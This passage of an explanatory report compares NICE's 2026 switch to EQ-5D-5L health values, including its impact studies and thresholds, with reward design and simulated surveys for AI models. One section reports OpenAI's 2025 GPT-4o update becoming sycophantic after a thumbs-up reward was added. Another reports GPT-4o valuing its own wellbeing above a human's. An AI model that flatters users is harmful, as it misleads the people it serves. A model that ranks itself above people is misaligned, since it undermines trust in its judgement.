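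Timing would also be an obstacle. The English auditors reported in 2018, more than five years after the last interview, and a developer would probably replace its model several times in that time. Checkpoints like those in the newer UK study would suit AI better, because an independent team could examine the first fifth of the judgements while the developer could still rewrite the instructions or retrain the labellers.

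## Impact studies of replacing a value set

A value set can pass every quality check and still change which treatments look worth funding. Before consulting on the new UK set, NICE commissioned a study of how past decisions would have looked with the new values. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 decisions that NICE published between 2016 and August 2024. Two of the three researchers had also audited the 2018 set.

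### Thirty-nine decisions recalculated

NICE gave the researchers the economic models behind the decisions. They replaced the health values in each model and left everything else unchanged, including costs and survival. The original values came from the three-level questionnaire, so the researchers first had to estimate how the same patients would have answered the five-level one. They used a statistical model based on about 50,000 people who had completed both versions. The results therefore reflect differences both in how people describe their health on the two questionnaires and in how the public values those descriptions.

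The values in the 39 decisions rose in almost every case, most of all for patients in poor health. The average across all states also rises, from 0.137 in the old set to 0.322 in the new one, although the worst state has nearly the same value in both (−0.594 and −0.567). The averages are weaker evidence because they cover different lists of states. At least one problem is at its worst level in 87% of the three-level states, compared with 67% of the five-level ones, and that difference alone would lower the old average.

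The 1990s formula probably explains part of this, because it subtracts an extra 0.269 from any state that includes an extreme problem. A treatment that reduced a patient's only extreme problem to a moderate one regained that 0.269, in addition to the value of the improvement.

The table combines the results with NICE's count of how common each kind of medicine was among 188 recent appraisals.

| Medicines | Decisions studied | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in ICER | Share of recent appraisals |
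|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% | 56% |
| Non-cancer, extending life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% | 23% |
| Non-cancer, not extending life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% | 20% |

All 17 cancer medicines became more cost-effective, while the medicines in all 11 bottom-row decisions became less so. In the middle row, seven ICERs fell and four rose. NICE counted a medicine as extending life if it added even one day, so this row can include medicines that mostly improve quality of life.

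The samples are small, and the researchers chose the decisions deliberately to get enough of each kind. The 58.8% comes from only ten appraisals, for conditions such as migraine, eczema and ulcerative colitis. NICE warns against applying it to every treatment that improves quality of life, because the effect depends on the size of the benefit and which dimensions of health improve. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Pennington and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019, when they tested 20 appraisals with the rejected 2018 set.

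### Why a narrower scale favours longer life

Suppose a treatment costs £40,000 and moves a patient from a health state valued at 0.5 to one valued at 0.7 for ten years. It gains 2 QALYs, at £20,000 each. If a new value set changes those values to 0.62 and 0.75, the patient's health improves just as much as before, but the gain is now 1.3 QALYs, at about £30,800 each.

A second treatment, also costing £40,000, leaves patients in the poorer state but gives them four more years of life. With the old values it gains 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs, again at £20,000 each. With the new values it gains 4 × 0.62 = 2.48 QALYs, at about £16,100 each. The two treatments cost the same per QALY before the switch, but afterwards one costs nearly twice as much per QALY as the other.

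If a new value set gives poor health a higher value, extending life in that state gains more QALYs and curing it gains fewer. A treatment that both improves health and extends life may therefore look better or worse after the switch. One that raises health from 0.5 to 0.7 for two years and then adds 2.8 years at the better level gains 2.36 QALYs with either set. If it added less than 2.8 years, it would look like worse value after the switch, and if it added more, it would look like better value.

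NICE explains the new results partly by a change in attitudes, because people in the new survey were less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health. It adds that the questionnaire and the methods have also changed. If the public now cares more about length of life, the old values had become wrong and the new ICERs correct them. If the change comes mainly from the wording or the interview, people with eczema or migraine may lose out for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. The 39 decisions don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers changed the questionnaire and the values together. A new British survey on the three-level questionnaire, like the recent Dutch one, would help distinguish between the two.

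OHE raises a different difficulty. Researchers ask people about their own lives in valuation interviews, but NICE has to set priorities among patients. When researchers ask how the health service should set those priorities at the end of life, many people prefer improving patients' quality of life to extending it, whereas the new values tend to shift NICE's calculations towards extending life. OHE does not regard the two findings as contradictory, since the questions differ, but the question about priorities is closer to the decision NICE has to make. Developers face a similar mismatch when they ask labellers which answer they would like for themselves and then use the results to decide what everyone gets.

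### From consultation to adoption

NICE decided in advance that the impact study would not influence whether it adopted the new values. Its plan for the change, *EQ-5D-5L value set* (2025), called the study "an educational exercise". A good argument for this is that a value set is meant to measure what the public prefers, and an agency that chose one according to which medicines benefited would invite companies to lobby for a favourable one. But ignoring the results completely would be a mistake, because a surprising result can also be a sign of a problem with the measurement.

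NICE opened its consultation on 15 April 2026, soon after researchers published the value set. The original closing date was 13 May, but NICE's *Modular updates 2026* (2026) gives the final date as 27 May. Under the modular update procedure, NICE normally sets the scope of a change, gathers evidence, drafts a recommendation, consults on it and revises it before putting the change into effect.

NICE's *Modular update* (2026), an equality assessment in the consultation papers, found 29 other treatments that did not extend life in a search of 214 recent appraisals. These treatments were for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, endometriosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and hearing loss. Many people with these conditions count as disabled under British equality law. Some of the conditions also mainly affect particular age groups. Doctors usually diagnose multiple sclerosis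 in people aged 20 to 40, while Parkinson's disease mostly affects people over 65.

NICE acknowledged "the potential for indirect discrimination", meaning that a rule applied equally to everyone could put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It also listed disabled people who stand to gain, including those with cancer, pulmonary fibrosis and lupus nephritis. It justified going ahead by arguing that the new values measure health benefits more accurately for everyone. A separate moral objection is that any such values are unfair to disabled people.

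To limit the harm, NICE promised to train its committees and tell them which groups might lose. Committees can already accept a higher ICER for a treatment that reduces health inequalities, or use a different questionnaire if the EQ-5D works badly for a condition. Both options existed before the switch, so they look weak as compensation. A different questionnaire would not help if the EQ-5D describes a patient's eczema well but the new values produce a smaller QALY gain.

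NICE also doubts that many patients will lose access. It points out that most medicines in the worst-affected group bring very small QALY gains, so even a small price cut can take thousands of pounds off the cost per QALY. But to cancel a 58.8% rise in the ICER, the extra cost of the treatment must fall by 37%. If a £10,000 medicine replaces one that costs £8,000, the extra cost is £2,000, and a 7.4% price cut is enough. If the medicine replaces nothing, the company has to cut the price by the full 37%. NICE based its optimism partly on confidential price data, which outsiders cannot check.

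A second study looked at the extra weight NICE gives to severe conditions. The new values changed that weight in only two of 57 decisions, one for spinal muscular atrophy in children and one for advanced bowel cancer. In both, the multiplier fell from 1.7 to 1.2, which by itself raises the cost per weighted QALY by about 42%. NICE did not study the effect on unpaid carers because few appraisals include them. Carers may lose as well, since OHE reports that they often have mild to moderate health problems, where the new scale is most compressed.

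Drug companies had reason to be divided, because some sell cancer medicines and others sell treatments for skin disease. Their trade body, the ABPI, examined 71 appraisals and found the same pattern as NICE. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that patients could lose access to some medicines or face new restrictions on them. The ABPI did not stop the change, and it now wants NICE to monitor the effects and add further protections if the new values keep medicines from patients.

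NICE confirmed the adoption in an interim methods statement on 27 August. Under the plan it had consulted on, the new values apply only to evaluations that start after the change, and NICE will not reopen old recommendations just to update the values. This spares patients from losing a treatment they already take, but a new migraine medicine may have to pass a harder test than its older competitors did.

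### The method and the price of a QALY

NICE controls how analysts count QALYs, but ministers can now decide how much the health service should normally pay for one. DHSC's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025) sets out their power to direct NICE on its standard cost-effectiveness threshold. The power took effect on 24 March 2026, and NICE does not have to consult on procedural changes that follow from a direction. In April, after the government's decision, NICE raised the threshold range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY (NICE, 2026).

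The government and NICE announced the two changes together, which makes them easy to confuse. A higher threshold helps every medicine that gains QALYs, whereas the new values help some medicines and harm others, so no single threshold could cancel the effect of the new values.

Before either change, the normal range went up to £30,000 per QALY. The medians from the 39 decisions suggest that, measured with the old values, the two changes together move this limit to roughly £39,800 for a typical cancer medicine and £22,000 for a typical non-cancer medicine that does not extend life. The higher threshold therefore does not fully offset the new value set for the second group. NICE expects the higher threshold to allow three to five more medicines or uses of medicines each year, on top of the roughly 70 it already recommends. It gives no estimate of how many the new value set might lead it to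 refuse.

NICE (2025) planned to apply the new threshold to every appraisal in progress, but the new values apply only to new appraisals. A medicine already under evaluation in the summer of 2026 could therefore be assessed with the higher threshold and the old values, which is the best combination for a treatment that only improves quality of life.

### Changing the reward of an AI system

AI developers change their rewards far more often than NICE replaces its value set, usually without telling anyone. The best-documented case became public because it went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed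 that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. An overall approval figure could have misled NICE similarly. The new values made 24 of the 39 decisions more cost-effective and 15 less so. These totals suggest a modest improvement but don't show how the effect differed by type of medicine.

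Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of changing reward weights in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They used separate reward models for the relevance, accuracy and completeness of answers. When they gave relevance less weight, the trained model wrote longer answers that covered more but also contained more irrelevant material. This resembles adopting a value set that gives pain less weight and anxiety more, except that changing the reward weights also changes the answers being scored.

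Compression can happen in AI rewards too. Suppose an old reward model scores a careful medical answer 2 points above a careless one, and a new reward model scores it 1.3 points above. Both rank the answers correctly, so they would do equally well on a test of ranking accuracy. But in the idealised calculation used earlier for RLHF, with β at 1 and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, training with the old reward produces the careful answer 88% of the time and training with the new one only 79%. Some training methods rescale the scores for each prompt, which would remove much of this difference. Without such rescaling, a developer could weaken the training on medical questions while leaving every ranking unchanged.

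Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a language model very slowly if it gives similar scores to the answers the language model tends to produce. A less accurate reward model with more widely spaced scores can do better, and the best choice can depend on which language model is being trained. Checking a new reward model against a list of correct rankings is therefore a poor substitute for training with it.

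A developer could copy the design of the 39-decision study by keeping a fixed collection of past prompts and sorting them by subject and type of user before seeing any results. Scoring the old answers with the new reward would take little compute and would show where the two rewards disagree. Biz and colleagues could hold the treatments fixed while they changed the values, but a language model trained on a new reward will write new answers. So the developer would also have to train the same starting model with each reward and compare the results group by group.

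Outsiders can compare the wording of old and new specifications when developers publish them. OpenAI releases dated versions of its Model Spec with a log of changes. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, said it expected to revise the document, and described seeking comments from outside experts. Changes in wording do not show how many answers will change or who will be worse off, the kinds of effects that NICE's impact study and equality assessment tried to estimate. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their reward models.

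After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, to add an opt-in testing phase, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. AI developers also have a partial equivalent of NICE's rule about new evaluations, since businesses that build on a model can often keep using a fixed version until the developer retires it. People using a chatbot, however, usually get the new model straight away.

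AI developers have less reason than NICE to promise in advance that an impact study will not influence their decision. NICE had separate evidence that the new values were right, from a national survey that followed an approved plan and was checked by outsiders. A developer that adds users' thumbs-up ratings to a reward has little evidence of that kind. If the trained model starts flattering people, the flattery is among the best evidence that the new reward is wrong.

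## Tests of language models as survey respondents

The UK valuation interviews took nine months. A language model could answer the same questions in an afternoon, and if its answers matched the public's, a developer could survey a simulated population before every training run.

Developers already use language models in place of some human labellers. When a model judges answers against a constitution, it applies a policy the developer has written. Predicting what a population wants is a different task, and the evidence on how well models do it is mixed.

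### Choosing between life stories

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most resembles a valuation survey. They showed Americans pairs of short biographies of fictional people and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The 28 basic stories covered family, work, hobbies and cause of death, and the researchers randomly varied income, age at death, year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health before the final illness.

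The survey had 3,050 respondents after excluding people who rushed or failed checks for AI use. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 of them, weighted to resemble US adults in age, gender, race, education and income. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the same pairs, with an instruction to answer as an adult American.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

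This is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two lives. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always picks the majority's favourite is right 80% of the time. It does better because it never picks the less popular life. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate a similar split in their study, with an average of 20% of people preferring the less popular life after allowing for careless or random answers. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, though the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points.

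A value set has to show how much of one good people would give up for another, as well as which options they would choose. Measured in income, GPT-5.4 without reasoning valued a longer life 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. Neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it valued them 126% and 75% more than people did, and the first difference was significant. Reasoning improved the model's predictions of which life people would choose but made its estimates of how much income they would give up for a longer life less accurate.

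When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. The model also responded much more than people did to the sentence about good health. People's response to that sentence was too weak and noisy for a useful comparison, so the study provides little evidence about health, the one attribute that a value set has to value correctly.

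Accuracy also depended on the model. GPT-4o valued a longer life within about 5% of the human figure, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's value was 72% below it. The human answers were needed to tell which model was more accurate.

### Synthetic patients and simulated drivers

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 some of a cancer patient's choices between treatments and had it predict others. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. The study had four experiments:

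- With the same 28 example choices for every patient, GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of the other 20 correctly.
- With randomly selected examples, it predicted 69.9%, and its accuracy varied more.
- With only five examples, it managed 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Ten examples raised this to 64%, and further examples added little.
- It did better when the two treatments differed more conspicuously.

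The researchers compare this accuracy to that of people who make medical decisions on a patient's behalf. But GPT-4 was making predictions about 50 synthetic patients, whom the researchers generated statistically from real patients' answers. *Who Needs Real Data Anyway?* reports that conclusions about cost-effectiveness can change substantially when analysts replace real patient data with synthetic data, especially if the original dataset had fewer than 1,000 patients.

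In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys, whose preferences varied more than those in the team's earlier work. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of the held-back choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five. A statistical formula had produced the choices, so a simple statistical model might have predicted them just as well.

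Conventional methods can also predict individual choices. Schneider, Devlin and colleagues (2024) built a personal EQ-5D-5L value set for each survey respondent, and the value sets predicted 78% of the respondents' choices that the researchers had held back. The tasks are too different to say whether this method is better than a language model, but anyone can inspect the weights in a personal value set.

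Transport economists have a closely related problem in estimating how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o rank 13 driving options from a 2001 survey that differed in time, cost and whether trucks were on the road. GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average, within the inflation-adjusted human range of $6.02 to $10.56.

GPT-4o's answers varied little with income. When the researchers raised the imaginary driver's wage from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of an hour rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. Real travellers' values depend much more on income. A planner who used GPT-4o's answers would therefore get a reasonable average but understate the difference between how rich and poor drivers value their time.

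The match also depended on the prices in the question. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with options costing up to about seven times as much. Their regression implies that, for a young female graduate earning $25 an hour and travelling on business, the value of an hour rose from about $8 to about $43. That is uncomfortably close to the sevenfold rise that would have occurred if GPT-4o had ignored the size of the prices and ranked the options in the same order each time. People's values also rise when a survey offers more expensive options, and the researchers count this as a similarity between GPT-4o and people. But it means the agreement at $7.92 is partly agreement about how to answer one particular set of questions.

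### Why an EQ-5D test would need unpublished answers

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a language model can reproduce an EQ-5D valuation survey. Checking a model's answers against the UK's 1990s formula would be nearly worthless, because the formula has been public for decades and a model that gave the right value for 11122 might be repeating it from training data. The travel-time result has the same weakness, since the 2001 survey's findings could have been in GPT-4o's training data.

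Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this by collecting GPT-5.4's choices before they published the human results. A research assistant had also written the stories by November 2022, before language models were in wide use. The model's partial success therefore can't come from memorized answers, although its training data may have included older research on similar trade-offs.

The forthcoming UK value set for children offers a similar opportunity. Before it is published, researchers could record several models' predictions, including the full spread of answers for each health state and the share of people who would judge that state worse than being dead. They could then compare these predictions with the interview results. They would need new unpublished data to test any model later trained on those results.

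### Lost variation and missing people

A model can predict the average survey answer well and still misrepresent the respondents. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The best model's predictions of each brand's share were off by about 5.5 percentage points on average.

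The models did much worse at predicting how many packs people would buy. A baseline that pooled all the human answers and used that one distribution to predict every promotion was off by an average of 0.64 packs per person, while the best model was off by 1.47. This error measures how far the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. Several models predicted the average quantity reasonably well but missed the spread, and asking models to reason before answering made their distributions less like the human ones.

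Researchers often try to restore the variation by telling a model whom to imitate. This helped little with the life stories. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, giving it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children raised its correlation with their choices from 0.326 to 0.330. Adding their answers to eight questions about attitudes raised it to 0.356. When the model reasoned first, the same information lowered the correlation.

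Part of the difficulty is that demographic descriptions leave out most of what makes people value health states differently. Schneider and colleagues found that demographic characteristics explained little of the variation in personal EQ-5D values. A model could predict exactly how the average 70-year-old woman values pain and still miss most of the disagreement among 70-year-old women.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reports the largest test, which covered about 70,000 people in the Global Preference Survey, a survey of traits such as patience and willingness to take risks. Eight models imitated the respondents using each person's demographics, location and language. The models' answers agreed modestly with individuals' answers, and the agreement got worse when the researchers averaged the answers by country. Averaging reduces random errors, so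 the worse agreement suggests the models made the same mistakes about many people in the same country.

The models' performance also varied with a country's economic development and digital infrastructure. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) likewise found uneven accuracy between countries. This undermines Abdel Haq and colleagues' suggestion that models could reveal the preferences of people who are hard to survey, including communities without internet access, because those communities have probably left the least writing for a model to learn from.

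Some results are more favourable. In *AI as Respondent*, Peng, Aassve and Cavalli compared five models with more than 11,000 people in China and the United States who had rated descriptions of families. The models broadly reproduced which features people valued and in what order. Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* describes synthetic consumers that reached 90% of the reliability people show when they answer the same survey twice, with a realistic spread of answers. A correct ranking may be enough to choose between product ideas, but not to calculate QALYs.

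### Trade-offs in the models themselves

A model answering as a member of the public may also bring in preferences from its own training. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured such preferences in 23 models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or saving a number of lives. Larger models chose more consistently, and their preferences were more similar to one another.

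The researchers then calculated exchange rates for GPT-4o. One Japanese life appeared to count as much as about ten American lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing, measured in QALYs, counted more than that of a middle-class American.

These rates depend heavily on a formula. For each good, the researchers fitted

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity, a is how strongly the model responds to quantity, and b is the utility of one unit. If a is the same for two countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

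exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

Suppose the gap in b is 0.46. If each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose the Japanese life over the American one only 63% of the time. If a is 1, one Japanese life equals 1.6 American lives, but if a is 0.2, it equals ten. A mild preference can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate when a model's choices depend little on the number of lives.

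Later work gives more reasons for caution. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently when their supposed working context changed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, depended on the wording. With a version that removed several sources of confusion, GPT-4o favoured the sacrifice at least 99% of the time, as OpenAI's reasoning models did. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that three of five models gave substantially different prices for people's time across three versions of a prompt.

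Other measurements have been more consistent. *EconEvals* (2025) found that changing the names of the people in a question had little effect on models' patience about money, but it tested no other changes to the prompt. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) tested 29 models and found that their answers to a risk questionnaire were related to the advice or ratings they gave in everyday dilemmas. The relationship was stronger when the models reasoned for longer.

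It is also unclear how much these preferences affect what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models picked their highest-rated outcome in more than 60% of open-ended questions. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models wrote no better when a preferred outcome supposedly depended on their work, even if that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Models seem to have measurable tendencies, but an exchange rate from one prompt is a poor estimate of how a model would act. These tendencies are still a problem for simulated surveys, because researchers can't easily tell whether an answer reflects the public or the model.

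### Simulated samples as a source of rewards

Mazeika and colleagues then retrained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, in which a language model played the citizens. The retraining reduced the Llama model's political bias, including on new questions. This is good evidence that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but it is no evidence that real citizens would have chosen that target.

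Using simulated people as labellers would also exaggerate how much the public agrees. In the life-story study, people's answers split about 71% to 29% on average. The study's estimate of random answering implies that GPT-5.4, asked repeatedly about one pair without reasoning, would pick the same life about 96% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred option a lead of 0.9 for a 71% majority and about 3.1 for a 96% majority. Training on the simulated answers would therefore push the system towards the majority's choice more than three times as hard as training on people's answers, even if GPT-5.4 had identified the majority correctly.

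No one in a simulated sample has agreed to take part or had a chance to object to the question. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) presents a method for generating more coherent survey answers, but warns that synthetic responses may distort minority views and "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

A safer approach is to survey some real people and use the model's predictions to make the results more precise. The researcher measures the model's average error on the people surveyed and subtracts it from the model's predictions for everyone else. In the standard version of this method, free predictions that have a correlation of r with people's answers reduce the number of answers needed to estimate an average by a fraction r². At GPT-5.4's best correlation of 0.36, the reduction is about 13%, so a survey that needed 1,000 answers would still need about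 870.

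## Moral arguments about whose preferences count

Researchers first have to decide whose preferences to use, whether they interview people or simulate them. Most national value sets use the answers of people imagining illnesses they do not have. A patient refused a treatment might reasonably ask why strangers' guesses about the illness should count for more than the patient's own knowledge of it.

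### The public's claim and the patients' claim

One argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the health service and should have a say in what it buys. Taxpayers are also potential patients, so a public health service works like insurance that people choose before they know what will go wrong. People who do not know which illness they will get have no reason to exaggerate how bad any one illness is. The Washington Panel, a group of American experts, used this last argument when it recommended public values in 1996. It appealed to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's test of what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

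The argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. The public has only a short description, such as "severe problems doing usual activities", which leaves out most of the details of a person's life.

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles containing arguments for using either patients' or the general public's valuations. They found that the debate often confuses who can judge most accurately how bad a health state is with who should decide how to spend public money. Paying taxes may entitle people to a say over the budget, but it doesn't help them judge how bad it is to be blind. On accuracy alone, the reviewers favour patients, though not conclusively. Two of them also helped build a Swedish value set from people's valuations of their own health, so they are not neutral, but their distinction is still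 useful.

The other two arguments for using the public's preferences, insurance and impartiality, also have weaknesses. People can insure themselves sensibly only against something they understand, and they do not all face the same risks. Patients often give their illness a higher value than the public does, which is the opposite of what they would do if they wanted to exaggerate the benefit of a cure.

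It is also unclear whether patients would benefit more from their own values or the public's. Patients give poor health higher values than the public does, and higher values favour treatments that extend life over those that cure, as with the new UK value set. Using patients' values would therefore help those hoping to live longer without a cure but disadvantage those hoping for one.

A healthy person may see little difference between being paralysed on one side and being paralysed and unable to speak, although the difference is enormous to someone living with either. But patients' view is also incomplete, because a time trade-off about their own health requires them to imagine full health. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) suggests that this may be as hard for someone with a long-standing lung disease as imagining the disease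 is for a healthy person.

### Why adaptation supports both sides

People who become ill or disabled often adapt. They learn new skills, take up different activities and change their minds about what matters. A cyclist who loses the use of their legs may take up wheelchair sport and enjoy it as much as cycling. Healthy people tend to underestimate this, partly because they imagine the shock of going blind instead of the years of living with blindness. If adaptation makes life better, the values the public gives to life with many disabilities are too low.

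Some patients adapt to illness by expecting less, or by forgetting what good health was like. Philosophers compare them to a happy slave, whose contentment does not make slavery acceptable. If patients have resigned themselves to a poor life, they value their health too highly, and a health service that relied on their valuations would do too little to help them.

Adaptation can also make patients' values an unfair basis for setting priorities. Suppose two people have the same impairment. One has worked hard to adapt and values life at 0.8, while the other has not and values it at 0.5. Curing the first gains 0.2 QALYs a year and curing the second gains 0.5, so the first person's effort has weakened their claim to treatment. Brazier and colleagues distinguish admirable adaptation, such as learning skills, from less desirable kinds, such as denial. But each person gives only one number of years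 in a time trade-off, so an analyst cannot subtract the part that comes from less desirable adaptation.

Brazier and colleagues would still use the public's values but would first inform people better. In one study they describe, members of the public heard recordings of people with rheumatoid arthritis explaining how they had adapted, and then gave the disease higher values. In another, 15 people valued 41 states repeatedly over six months, and group discussion made no significant difference to their values. Researchers have tended to judge such exercises by whether the public's values moved closer to patients' values, which assumes that the patients were right. Brazier and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove people became better informed.

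### How illness changes people's answers

On average, patients give health states modestly higher values than the general public does. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), in *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, combined 30 studies and found a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but no difference when values were measured with the standard gamble. Mental illness may be an exception, since some evidence suggests that people who have experienced it give it lower values than the public does.

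Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, tested whether better information could explain why people with severe depression might value health differently from others. They reanalysed UK adults' choices between lives that differed in health and length. Severe depression might teach someone what depression is like, but it should give them no special knowledge of pain. If people with depression also value pain differently from everyone else, they probably differ in their preferences as well as their knowledge.

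The study compared 59 people who had severe or extreme anxiety or depression with 130 similar people who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they valued anxiety and depression. But at every level of pain, the first group subtracted between 0.26 and 0.39 more from a health state's value. For extreme pain, they subtracted 0.64, compared with 0.38 in the other group.

This evidence is tentative because the sample was small and accounting for respondents' own health did not clearly improve the model's fit. The consistency across all four levels of pain is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model compares each level with having no pain, and a chance error in that baseline would shift all four estimates together. If larger studies confirm the result, patients' better knowledge won't be enough to justify using their values, because doing so would also favour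 their preferences over other people's. In *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?* (2005), Brazier and other colleagues similarly call the choice between the two groups ultimately normative.

### Experience-based values in Sweden

Sweden went further than most countries towards using the values of people who are ill. In 2003 its benefits agency, now called TLV, advised companies that it preferred values from people in a health state to average values from people who had only read a description of it. In *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, Burström, Sun and colleagues (2013) built value sets for the three-level questionnaire from a survey in which more than 45,000 people valued their own current health.

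Sweden's time trade-off values run from 0.34 for the worst health state to 0.97 for the best, according to *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system*, a study of hip replacement patients. Curing someone in the worst state therefore gains 0.63 QALYs a year with the Swedish values, but 1.59 with the UK's 1990s values. Keeping someone alive in that state for a year gains 0.34 QALYs with the Swedish values and loses 0.59 with the UK values.

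Experience is only one possible reason for this gap. The Swedish survey asked people how many years in full health would be worth as much as ten years in their current state. The lowest possible answer is zero years, so no value can be negative. The wording may also have discouraged people from giving up years of life for better health. *Influence of elicitation procedure and phrasing on health state valuations* (2019) tested the Swedish question on people with diabetes in China, who gave their own health an average value of 0.87. Similar patients gave an average of 0.70 when interviewers adjusted the number of years step by step. Rewording the Swedish question so that it no longer mentioned having ten years left to live or giving up time lowered the average to 0.74.

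Few very ill people took part in the Swedish survey. Only about one respondent in a thousand reported the worst level of mobility, and nobody reported 95 of the 243 possible states. Brazier and colleagues suspect that the people most affected by their illness are the least likely to complete such a survey. That would raise the values of severe states, because the answers would come from those coping best.

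Swedish researchers have since built both kinds of value set for the five-level questionnaire. Burström, Teni and colleagues (2020) again used people's valuations of their own health for *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States*. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* (Sun, Chuang and colleagues, 2022) uses interviews with 785 members of the public about health states described to them.

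The official rule has become less clear. In *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), TLV proposed repealing its 2003 advice. Its replacement, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), has applied since 1 October. It requires the values to start from patients in the health state describing how they experience their quality of life. They may do this through a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, as long as the company states which value set it used. The new text no longer ranks experience-based values above the public's. Read literally, it seems to allow NICE's approach, in which patients describe their health and the public values the descriptions. But TLV said in the consultation that it already applied these criteria, so it may not have intended any change.

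### Questions about oneself and about other people

In valuation interviews, people answer a personal question, but a health service also faces the social question of whom to help first. People's sincere answers to the two questions can support different policies.

In the earlier example of end-of-life care, personal answers tend to favour longer life, while social answers tend to favour comfort. OHE notes that NICE cited the public's priorities when it replaced the extra weight for life-extending treatments near the end of life with severity weights.

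Suppose a patient with a year to live is in a state valued at 0.6. A drug that adds six months gains 0.3 QALYs, while care that raises the value to 0.8 for the year gains 0.2, so the drug looks better. If the untreated state were valued at 0.4, the drug would gain 0.2 and the care 0.4. Yet people whose own survey answers favour the drug might still want the health service to give priority to comfort.

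In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the UK about medical gambles with their own life satisfaction, and about policies that would leave some people better off and others worse off. Respondents knew that a policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. When death was not one of the outcomes, 73% were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives.

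This is a problem for the veil-of-ignorance argument, which treats a choice about society as a gamble over one's own place in it. If people thought that way, the two kinds of aversion would be equal. The result has limits, though, because the personal questions always came first, the two sets of questions described different situations, and the study was about life satisfaction, not EQ-5D states.

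One solution is to use personal answers to measure how bad an illness is, and social answers to decide how much priority to give it. NICE does roughly this when it multiplies QALYs by a severity weight. But OHE reports that, in its own research, the current weights matched the public's priorities poorly.

### The disability objection

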